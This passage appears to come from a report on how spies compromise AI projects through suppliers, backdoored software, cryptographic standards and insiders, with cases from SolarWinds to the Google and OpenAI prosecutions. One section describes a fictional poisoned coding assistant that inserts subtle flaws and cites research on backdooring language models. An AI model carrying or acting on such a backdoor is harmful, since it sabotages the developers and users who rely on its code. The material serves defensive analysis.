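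Thompson's moral was that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, however closely you read it. He added that he could have put the backdoor in other programs, or even in a chip's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect. *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes based on forum posts, reports that he did carry out the attack on colleagues. A small mistake in the backdoor exposed it when one of them noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it translated itself.

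In a 2009 dissertation, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler proposed a partial defence, which is to translate the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from a different maker, and then use the result to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, this should reproduce it byte for byte. But the check fails if the second compiler contains the same backdoor, and no AI project could repeat it for every program and chip it uses, so it has to trust some of its suppliers.

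### Attacks that need no click

Many spies don't need a backdoor, because they can exploit mistakes that programmers have left in the software. In September 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described how the Pegasus spyware had got into a Saudi activist's iPhone. The phone had received PDFs disguised as animated pictures through Apple's iMessage, and it processed them automatically, without the activist opening anything.

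The documents contained images in an old format for compressing scanned pages, and Apple's code for reading that format had an arithmetic mistake. Google's security researchers analyzed the attack a few months later. They found that NSO Group's engineers had combined more than 70,000 simple operations on black and white pixels into a small working computer inside the phone's memory, which carried out the rest of the attack. The researchers ranked the attack among the most sophisticated they had seen.

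Citizen Lab thought that the attack had worked since at least February 2021. Apple patched the flaw within a week of hearing about it. Until then, a government that had bought Pegasus could have used it to read Ines's encrypted messages and listen through her phone's microphone. The government would have learned that the project existed, how far it had got and some of its methods. It probably wouldn't have got the model weights, because few people keep them on a phone.

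Installing patches promptly doesn't stop attacks on zero-days, which are flaws that don't yet have a patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. It estimates that in 2025, attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out.

A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how hackers exploited zero-days in Microsoft's Exchange email servers from January 2021. The White House linked the hackers to China's Ministry of State Security. Microsoft disclosed the flaws in March, when about 400,000 customers were at risk. By then, the hackers had left small programs on some servers that let them return even after the owner installed the patch.

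### A weakened standard

Ines's phone needs secret numbers that nobody can guess, such as the power it picks when it agrees on a key with Tomas's phone. A program called a random number generator supplies them. A spy who can predict its output can work out the keys without attacking the cipher.

In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had designed. It used two published constants, and the standard did not explain how they were chosen. The following year Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output.

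In a simplified example, the published constants are 5 and 2, and the generator holds a secret number called its state. To produce an output, it raises 5 to the power of the state and takes the remainder after dividing by 23. It then computes its next state from the current one in the same way, using 2 instead of 5. If the state is 7, the output is 17 and the next state is 13, so the next output is 21.

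With numbers of a realistic size, an outsider who saw the output 17 could not work back to the state 7, so the next output, 21, would look random. But whoever picked the constants knows that 5² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. Raising 2 to the power of the state therefore leaves the same remainder as squaring the output. The spy squares 17 to get 289, divides by 23 and finds the remainder, 13, which is the generator's next state. From that state, he can calculate every later output. The real generator used elliptic curves and dropped a few digits from each output, and the spy would have had to guess those digits.

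In September 2013 The New York Times reported that documents from Snowden pointed to an NSA backdoor in the standard, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The mathematics shows only that the NSA could have kept the secret number, and outsiders cannot test whether it did.

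The American company Juniper Networks used the same generator, but with its own constant, in firewalls that encrypted customers' traffic. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. Somebody had replaced Juniper's constant in 2012, and presumably knew the secret number that went with the new one. For about three years, that person could have decrypted traffic sent through the affected firewalls. Bloomberg, citing people involved in Juniper's investigation, reported in 2021 that Chinese hackers had made the change.

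The intruder had changed a single number in a design that already made hidden access possible. American phone companies had a similar problem when Salt Typhoon reached the wiretap systems the law required them to build. An intelligence service that weakens a product for its own use can't be sure that no one else will exploit the weakness.

### A tampered update

A large supply-chain compromise began at SolarWinds, a Texas company that sold Orion, a program administrators use to monitor their networks. According to GAO, hackers entered the company's network as early as January 2019. The American government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

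The hackers inserted their code during the automated process that turns source code into the finished product, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. They did not change the source code that SolarWinds' programmers worked on, so a programmer who read it would not have found the backdoor, as with Thompson's compiler. The hackers tested this method in October 2019 and inserted the real backdoor the following February. SolarWinds then signed the updates and offered them to customers from late March to early June 2020.

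After installation, the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks. It then sent information about the customer's network to the hackers, who chose which customers to pursue. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update, but SolarWinds estimates that the hackers went on to break into fewer than 100 of them. Most of the difference came from the hackers' choice of targets. In addition, some customers had downloaded the update without installing it, and others had installed it on machines without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the hackers.

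The White House's count was slightly higher, at about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. The hackers may have entered some of these by other routes. The figure of 18,000, which many news reports gave as the number of victims, is the number of possible targets the hackers could have chosen from.

If Tomas had installed Orion at the data center, the hackers would have received a description of his network even if they had never heard of the project. A leased building with a dull name and thousands of AI chips would have stood out among 18,000 customers. A tampered update can therefore reveal a secret project's existence and give hackers a way to steal its weights.

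The victims included suppliers to other victims. WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* lists Microsoft, Intel and Cisco among the victims. Microsoft found that the hackers had downloaded small parts of the source code for its email software and its cloud service Azure, according to TechTarget's *The SolarWinds attacks*. The hackers could have searched this code for new flaws, but nobody has shown that they did.

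### A patient volunteer

Much of the software companies rely on comes from unpaid volunteers. One of them, Lasse Collin, maintained xz Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructs the attack on xz Utils in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, useful improvements. Other accounts, which nobody has traced to real people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Collin had written openly about his mental health and about having little time for the project, which was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more control, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions. The version published in February 2024 contained a backdoor into servers that administrators log into remotely.

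Five weeks later, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on databases, told other programmers about the backdoor in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). He had noticed that logging in to a test machine took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, traced the delay to xz, and found that part of the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public source code. Most Linux distributions had not yet included the affected versions, or had included them only in test releases.

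Freund could investigate because the software was open, but he was looking because the backdoor was slow. A better-made one might have spread to servers all over the world. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and no government has formally accused another. More than two years of patient work, apparently by several people or one person with several accounts, would suit either an intelligence service or a well-organised criminal group.

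The operation probably cost little beyond salaries. Whoever ran it spent more than two years winning one volunteer's trust, and could have gained access to any project that used the affected servers.

### A supplier owned by spies

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments in the second half of the 20th century. In February 2020 The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed that the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. Their reporting drew on the two services' internal histories of the operation. The Americans and Germans had the machines produce encryption they could break, then read the messages of customers such as Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan.

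The purchase price was about $5.75 million. The customers then paid for the machines, so the owners profited from spying on them. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s, while the CIA kept its stake until 2018.

The operation did not stay completely secret. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, and The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the machines were rigged. Some governments became suspicious, but many kept buying. The Soviet Union and China, whose messages Washington most wanted to read, were never customers. They distrusted Western machines and made their own, which was expensive but apparently protected them from this operation.

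An AI project's best protection against hidden weaknesses in encryption products is probably to use published designs that many independent experts have examined. The owners of Crypto AG could hide weaknesses in its products partly because customers could not study the designs. A project could also avoid this risk by writing its own encryption software, but amateurs who do so usually introduce worse mistakes.

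### Altered equipment

An intelligence service can also tamper with an honest supplier's goods on their way to the customer. An NSA document from June 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how the agency diverted parcels of network equipment to a secret site. Staff opened the boxes, installed hidden access in the equipment, resealed the boxes and sent them on. Photographs showed staff working on a box with Cisco's logo. According to the document, one altered device sent to the Syrian state telephone company connected to the NSA months later and gave it access to the network.

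Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later offered to send equipment for some sensitive customers to unrelated addresses. The NSA had to work on each parcel by hand and know which ones to intercept. The imagined project would be hard to attack this way while outsiders didn't know it existed. But an order for thousands of AI chips is hard to hide from the companies that make and ship them.

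Altering equipment at the factory would reach more customers. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had put chips the size of a grain of rice onto server boards made for the American company Supermicro. It wrote that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and cited 17 unnamed sources.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail, and Apple's chief executive asked Bloomberg to withdraw it. The American Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its report and published a longer one in 2021, which described investigations by American agencies. Supermicro rejected that report too.

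The story is not good evidence that China has altered servers at the factory. If hidden chips had reached almost 30 companies, somebody should have been able to produce one, and nobody has done so in public. The denials are weaker evidence against the story, because companies sometimes have reasons to deny a break-in and officials may protect a secret investigation. Engineers have since shown that such a chip is feasible, but that does not make the story likely.

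### How long hidden access lasts

The cases with known dates differ enormously.

| Case | Access began | Discovery | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus through iMessage | By February 2021 | September 2021 | At least 7 months |
| Juniper's replaced constant | 2012 | December 2015 | About 3 years |
| SolarWinds' own network | January 2019 | Late 2020 | Nearly 2 years |
| SolarWinds' customers | From late March 2020 | Late 2020 | Up to about 8 months |
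| Backdoor in xz Utils | February 2024 | March 2024 | About 5 weeks |
| Crypto AG | 1970 | 2020, after the CIA had sold its stake | About 48 years |

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government links to the Chinese state, also kept hidden access to some American networks for at least five years, according to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. Its targets were mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* describes one target, a small public electricity company in Massachusetts.

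The hackers stayed hidden by doing very little. They logged in with real employees' stolen passwords, used the administrators' own tools and sometimes avoided logging in outside working hours. They returned periodically to copy the latest passwords. Because this pattern did not fit ordinary espionage, CISA and its partners concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis. A thief who wants model weights has to move a large file out of the building, which gives defenders more to notice. Five years therefore overestimates how long such a thief would stay hidden, but a spy who only reads researchers' notes might stay hidden nearly that long.

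Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) reports that the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days in the company's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. The overall figure is so low partly because many criminals tell their victims about the break-in. In ransomware cases, where attackers lock a victim's files and demand money, 44% of victims first heard of the break-in from the attackers.

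Spies used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that stayed hidden for 393 days on average. They installed it on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. Many organisations delete their activity records after 90 days, so by the time they found BRICKSTORM, they could no longer tell how the intruder had entered. An AI project in that position might know that a spy had been in its network for a year, but not whether the spy had copied its model weights.

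Even 122 days is probably too low for espionage as a whole, because the figure leaves out intrusions that nobody has found. If victims eventually discover half of all intrusions by spies, they have found only a quarter of the total after 122 days. In those four months, an intruder could watch the imagined project plan a training run, carry it out and test the result.

### What an AI project depends on

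A new server comes with a small second computer on its board, called a baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to restart the server or replace its software remotely, even when the main machine is off. Whoever controls this chip can control the server without appearing in the main system's records. In 2025 CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in management software that many server makers use, made by the American company AMI.

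Tomas then installs the chip maker's driver, which lets the operating system use the AI chips and runs with nearly unlimited rights. The thieves who broke into NVIDIA in 2022 also took certificates for signing its software, and criminals soon used them to make malicious programs look like NVIDIA's own.

The training software consists largely of free packages, which install further packages that Tomas may never have heard of. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, one of the most widely used tools for training AI models. For about five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux could receive the false component, which copied login keys and other files from their machines. The uploader claimed to be a researcher and apologised.

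If the project rents its servers, it also has to trust the cloud company. Several customers' systems often share one physical machine, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Mandiant found attackers who had taken over this software and copied whole virtual disks without logging in to the systems that used them. A thief could steal model weights the same way unless the project encrypts the disk that holds them and keeps the key elsewhere.

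Finally, Ines and her colleagues write much of their code with an AI assistant. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that the creator of the coding tool Claude Code had AI write all of his code contributions in December 2025. Such an assistant can read the source code, which reveals the project's methods, and can often run commands. Mandiant investigated malware that looked for AI tools on infected machines and used one to search for passwords and access keys.

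Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about a spy who tampers with the assistant itself. In a scenario set in 2028, Chinese operatives fill public code collections with material that a leading developer then uses for training. The resulting assistant adds subtle flaws when it recognises American software. Engineers install it across the economy, and nine months pass before anyone discovers the tampering.

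The scenario is fiction, but research supports one part of it. Anthropic researchers built backdoors into models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 malicious documents, and the larger models they tested did not need more. But those models were all much smaller than leading ones, and the backdoor only made them produce gibberish. An assistant that writes subtle flaws for chosen victims and passes its developer's tests would be much harder to make.

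### The arithmetic of many suppliers

If one supplier has a chance *p* of letting a spy in this year, it has a chance of 1 − *p* of keeping him out. If the project has *n* suppliers and their risks are independent, the chance that all of them keep him out is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one lets him in is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 10% with ten suppliers, 63% with 100, and 87% with 200. Reducing *p* to 0.1% for each of the 200 suppliers would lower the chance to 18%. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, which surely differs between Microsoft and a part-time volunteer. Still, the formula shows why a project with many suppliers can be in danger even if each of them is quite safe.

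Suppliers are not independent of one another, because they share compilers, cloud companies, free software packages and, increasingly, AI assistants. A spy who gets into one of these may reach dozens of suppliers at once.

Suppose 100 suppliers each have a 1% risk of letting a spy in, and half of that risk comes from an AI assistant they all use. The spy then has a 0.5% chance of subverting the assistant, which would compromise all 100 suppliers at once. Each supplier also has a separate 0.5% risk. The chance that at least one lets the spy in is 1 − 0.995¹⁰¹, or about 40%, compared with 63% if the suppliers' risks were independent. If all of the risk came from the assistant, the chance would be only 1%.

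Shared risks therefore make it more likely that the project gets through the year untouched, but any failure affects every supplier. It is practically impossible for all 100 suppliers to fail in the same year if their risks are independent, but with the shared assistant it happens once in 200 years on average. The project would then have no clean supplier to fall back on, and defences that depend on comparing two suppliers, such as Wheeler's check on compilers, would not work.

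A determined attacker violates the assumption in another way, because he can study the list of suppliers and target the weakest. An average value of *p* is therefore too optimistic for a project he has chosen, though probably too pessimistic for one he has never heard of. He may gain access to such a project through one of its suppliers and never use it, as happened with nearly all of the 18,000 SolarWinds customers.

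### Whether every project is already compromised

The cases suggest that a capable state could get into almost any AI project it chose, but they do not show that foreign intelligence services are already inside all of them.

Hidden access costs money to obtain and to use. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone, which is at least half the budget of an OC4 operation on RAND's scale. Even if a state reuses the tool, it has to pay people who speak the target's language and understand the stolen material. An intelligence service that copied everything from 18,000 networks would need an enormous staff to make sense of it.

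Using the access can also destroy it. Apple's patch closed the iMessage flaw to every buyer of Pegasus at once, including those whose operations nobody had noticed. The SolarWinds hackers lost their access after they broke into the security company FireEye, whose staff traced the intrusion to Orion.

The formula for suppliers also applies to the spy. Suppose each organisation in which he uses a backdoor has a 1% chance of discovering it. The chance that at least one discovers it is about 10% if he uses it on ten organisations, 63% if he uses it on 100, and almost 100% if he uses it on 1,000. Since one discovery may end his access to all the other organisations, he has good reason to use the backdoor on only a few valuable targets. The SolarWinds hackers behaved as if they had reasoned this way.

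Neither cost nor the fear of discovery offers customers much protection when an intelligence service secretly controls their supplier. Crypto AG is the best example. Its owners read the messages of dozens of governments for decades, because the machines behaved normally and the messages could be intercepted elsewhere. The owners never had to enter a customer's building or computer, so reading one more customer's messages added little risk. An intelligence service that secretly controlled a popular cloud company or AI assistant might be in a similar position.

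These limits also protect some AI projects far more than others. A state that can carry out 100 OC4 operations a year and considers AI a priority can target the ten best-known developers. One can reasonably believe that it has already got into most of them, but the case rests on the state's motives and abilities, since nobody has published proof. The imagined project, with its dull name and leased building, is safer as long as no intelligence service thinks to look for it. But if Tomas installs a compromised update, a description of his network may reach an intelligence service anyway.

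## People as a source of leaks

A spy who has copied a thousand files from the imagined project's network may still not know which of its experiments worked, but Ines knows and could explain it in a casual conversation.

Ines is a potential insider, meaning someone who passes on information they have legitimate access to. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) recall that AI researchers were giving them updates on unpublished training runs as early as 2020, when the two were outsiders. They run Gladstone AI, which wrote an earlier report on AI risks for the State Department, and they say such leaks are still extremely common. An intelligence service that wants more specific information has to find someone who is willing to provide it or can't refuse.

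### Why insiders pass on secrets

Money is the most familiar reason for leaking secrets. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames was in debt when he offered his services to the Soviet embassy in 1985, and Moscow paid him more than $2 million. Technology companies have had similar cases. Paul reported in *Former Twitter employee accused of spying for Saudis pleads not guilty* that American prosecutors had accused Ahmad Abouammo in 2019 of looking up the email address and telephone number of a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family. He had received a luxury watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent.

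Many leading AI researchers are already rich, so they would cost more to bribe than a technician who replaces disks in a data center. The technician earns an ordinary salary and may have physical access to the model's weights.

Other insiders act from conviction. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years because she objected to American policy in Latin America, and took almost no money. Several of the atomic spies also had political motives. An AI researcher might likewise decide that no single company or country should control the technology, and see leaking it as a duty.

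A grievance can be enough to make someone pass secrets to a foreign state. The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard in 1983, shortly before he was due to go to Moscow, and he then sold the KGB what he had learned while preparing for the job. Dismissals are common at AI companies, and the people who leave still know what they learned there.

Finally, an intelligence service can threaten someone or their family. Former intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that China's Ministry of State Security may first limit a relative's medical care or career, then seize property or imprison family members. One said that a power cut in Berkeley terrified Chinese students in a dormitory because they could not make a required check-in and feared that their families would suffer. The official, who is unnamed, was repeating what a dormitory assistant had said, so the story can't show how common the practice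 is. Human rights groups have documented similar pressure on the families of Chinese dissidents and Uyghurs abroad, but the public record contains much less about engineers.

### How outsiders get close

A recruiter rarely begins by asking for a secret. In 2017 a Chinese university invited an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines, to give a talk, and paid him $3,500 plus travel costs. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, was one of his hosts and claimed to work for a science association. Xu gradually asked for more, including a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. By then the FBI was helping the engineer write his replies. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet the engineer. An American court later sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison, but the United States released him in a 2024 prisoner exchange.

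The engineer could have told himself that every early step was a normal part of professional life. AI researchers also give paid talks and answer questions from strangers, and a project that forbade these activities would make its staff conspicuous.

Spies can also use job advertisements to identify people with access to secrets. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, most of them from Americans with security clearances. An advertisement for AI consultants could similarly produce a partial staff list for the imagined project if some of its engineers applied.

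Business dealings give a spy a reason to meet senior executives. Swan, Haberman and colleagues reported in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* (New York Times, October 2026) that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former senior executive at the Singapore data center company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Surveillance of her showed a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. President Trump learned of the findings about a year before the report and chose not to act on them.

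Nvidia replied that meeting customers was part of a chief executive's job and that customers like Megaspeed received ordinary business information, not sensitive trade secrets. The Chinese embassy called the allegations smears, and Alice Huang did not respond to the newspaper. The newspaper's sources were unnamed people who had been briefed on classified surveillance. They did not establish what she had passed on or whether it was valuable, so the article is better evidence of what American agencies believe than of what Beijing learned. When officials first briefed Trump, they did not think that Jensen Huang knew of any spying, though some senior officials have since come to doubt that he was unaware.

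If the agencies are right, a friendship like this could endanger a project that neither person works for, because chip sellers know who is placing large orders.

A spy can also apply for a job. North Korea has placed thousands of remote workers in foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. She kept the companies' laptops at her home to make it look as if the workers were in the United States. Their main aim was to earn salaries for the North Korean government, but anyone in such a job can also copy files.

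*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company said that applicants with false identities target it too and that it expected this to continue. Anthropic also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on people after they joined. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic described the false applications as having already happened. It did not say that any of these applicants had been hired.

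### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who used his real name. Ding, a Chinese national with permanent residence in the United States, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI supercomputers. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files described how Google builds and runs the equipment that trains its models, covering its AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The charges did not concern model weights.

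Within weeks of the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a line about Google's computing platform from a document he circulated that November: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern scan his badge at Google's office so that he would appear to be there.

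According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text into a note-taking program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. Google noticed a further upload in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched its records and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was made 19 months before.

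In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but left the trade secret convictions in place. He ruled that the prosecution had not proved such knowledge or intent for the period from May 2022 to April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023.

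On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for such a brazen theft. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that he is appealing. In October the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Sanctions don't require the proof needed for a criminal conviction, so they don't restore the espionage verdict. It is therefore wrong to call Ding a convicted Chinese spy, although a state could have benefited from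 his theft without directing it.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company then put a camera in the room, which filmed the engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan checking behind the television. The same day, he left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder in another room. The FBI arrested Alfozan, a Saudi national with American permanent residence, on 9 October.

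The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that a Saudi national was charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. A grand jury indicted him on that single count on 27 October, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. The maximum sentence is five years. He has pleaded not guilty.

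The executives who used the room often discussed unpublished research and OpenAI's technical progress, according to a prosecution filing described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors also alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had urged Alfozan over WhatsApp to join a Saudi AI initiative. The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, adds that he had been in contact with the Saudi communications minister and had searched OpenAI's internal information about its meetings with the minister's department. Prosecutors said his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting with a foreign government.

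The accused OpenAI employee's lawyers call him an overcurious tinkerer. They told the court that devices found in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. He was about to start parental leave, and had travelled to and from Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years. The leave and past trips could innocently explain the flight, but not a hidden recorder.

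Nobody has publicly shown that a foreign government sponsored him. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing the following week, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade secret material on his computer, but this does not prove theft, since he worked at OpenAI. The company said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

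Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered the defendant's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release because of his Saudi connections. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. The trial should begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026), though the defence plans to seek a delay.

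In 2026, before the arrest, a former AI researcher turned whistleblower made a much broader accusation that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic. Daily Sabah notes that he gave no evidence. Harris and Harris wrote in 2025 that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI developer, based on the judgement of former officials and the weak security that insiders described to them. This is some reason to think infiltration is likely, but it doesn't identify any spies.

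### Restricted rooms, vetting and monitoring

AI companies have begun to copy government defences. According to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarises, OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. A locked door might have kept Alfozan out, because he had no authority to enter the meeting room. OpenAI reportedly found the recorder during a routine check, but prosecutors say he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. Checking every room every day would leave a recorder less time to work, but would take more staff time and cause more interruptions.

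Vetting means investigating people before giving them access. It would probably not have stopped Ding, who seems to have begun copying files three years after Google hired him. Repeated checks would address this, but they would put many innocent people under suspicion. In 2003 the American National Research Council calculated what would happen if an organisation with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, used a lie detector test, which it assumed to be far more accurate than the evidence justified. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If the organisation relaxed the test until only about 40 people failed, eight of the spies would pass. At the stricter setting, the imagined project would suspect about 32 of its 200 staff even if none of them were spies.

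Government background checks use more than a lie detector, but several intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the ordinary process for Top Secret clearance is too slow and ignores useful public information. Gekker and colleagues list vetting people for access to sensitive AI as a priority, but not as one of their ten most important.

Compartmentation limits what an insider can reveal. If the imagined project divides its methods among ten teams, one informant can pass on only about a tenth of them. But a team may then spend three months on an idea that another team has already found useless. System administrators are also hard to confine to one compartment, because they maintain everybody's computers. After the disclosures by Edward Snowden, who was a system administrator, the NSA began requiring two people for some administrators' work.

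AI assistants can undo compartmentation if they search all of a company's documents. Prosecutors say Alfozan asked one of OpenAI's own tools about meeting rooms, calendars and where the executives sat, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings*. He didn't have to ask a colleague, who might have wondered why he wanted to know, but the tool kept a record of his questions.

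Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. Harris and Harris want a government-backed project to go much further, monitoring communications continuously and inspecting personal phones and laptops. They admit that this would slow research and frustrate researchers. Some would leave for a competitor and take the project's methods with them.

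Monitoring can also silence people who have good reasons to talk. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that AI companies were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of speaking to the American government. Recording every contact with outsiders makes it easier for a company to catch a spy, but also to identify an employee who reported a safety problem to a regulator.

### The dispute over foreign nationals

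A senior researcher at a leading American developer told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris argue that China can put pressure on anyone with family or property there, including some American citizens. They propose tougher vetting, covering relatives and travel, rather than excluding all such people. They also want to expand a programme that lets American national laboratories employ foreigners with limited access. They accept that some of the most capable researchers might fail the checks.

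Critics reply that American AI depends on Chinese researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Most Chinese researchers seem to want to stay. Of 100 leading ones who were at American institutions in 2019, the Carnegie Endowment found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

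A country that drives out scientists with sensitive knowledge may strengthen its rival. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism, and left for China in 1955 after years of partial house arrest. He then led the development of China's missiles.

The critics' other main evidence is the China Initiative, which the Department of Justice started in 2018 to fight economic espionage. Prosecutors increasingly targeted academics who had failed to disclose Chinese funding or positions. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the programme's cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases involved charges of economic espionage or trade secret theft. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, although many of the others were abroad or awaiting trial. Prosecutors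 dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor, a year after his arrest. The department ended the programme in 2022. In its review, it found no racial bias in the prosecutions but conceded that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

The perception itself had effects. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. But the Initiative's record doesn't show that Chinese spying is imaginary, since the department also counted the case against Xu Yanjun among its successes.

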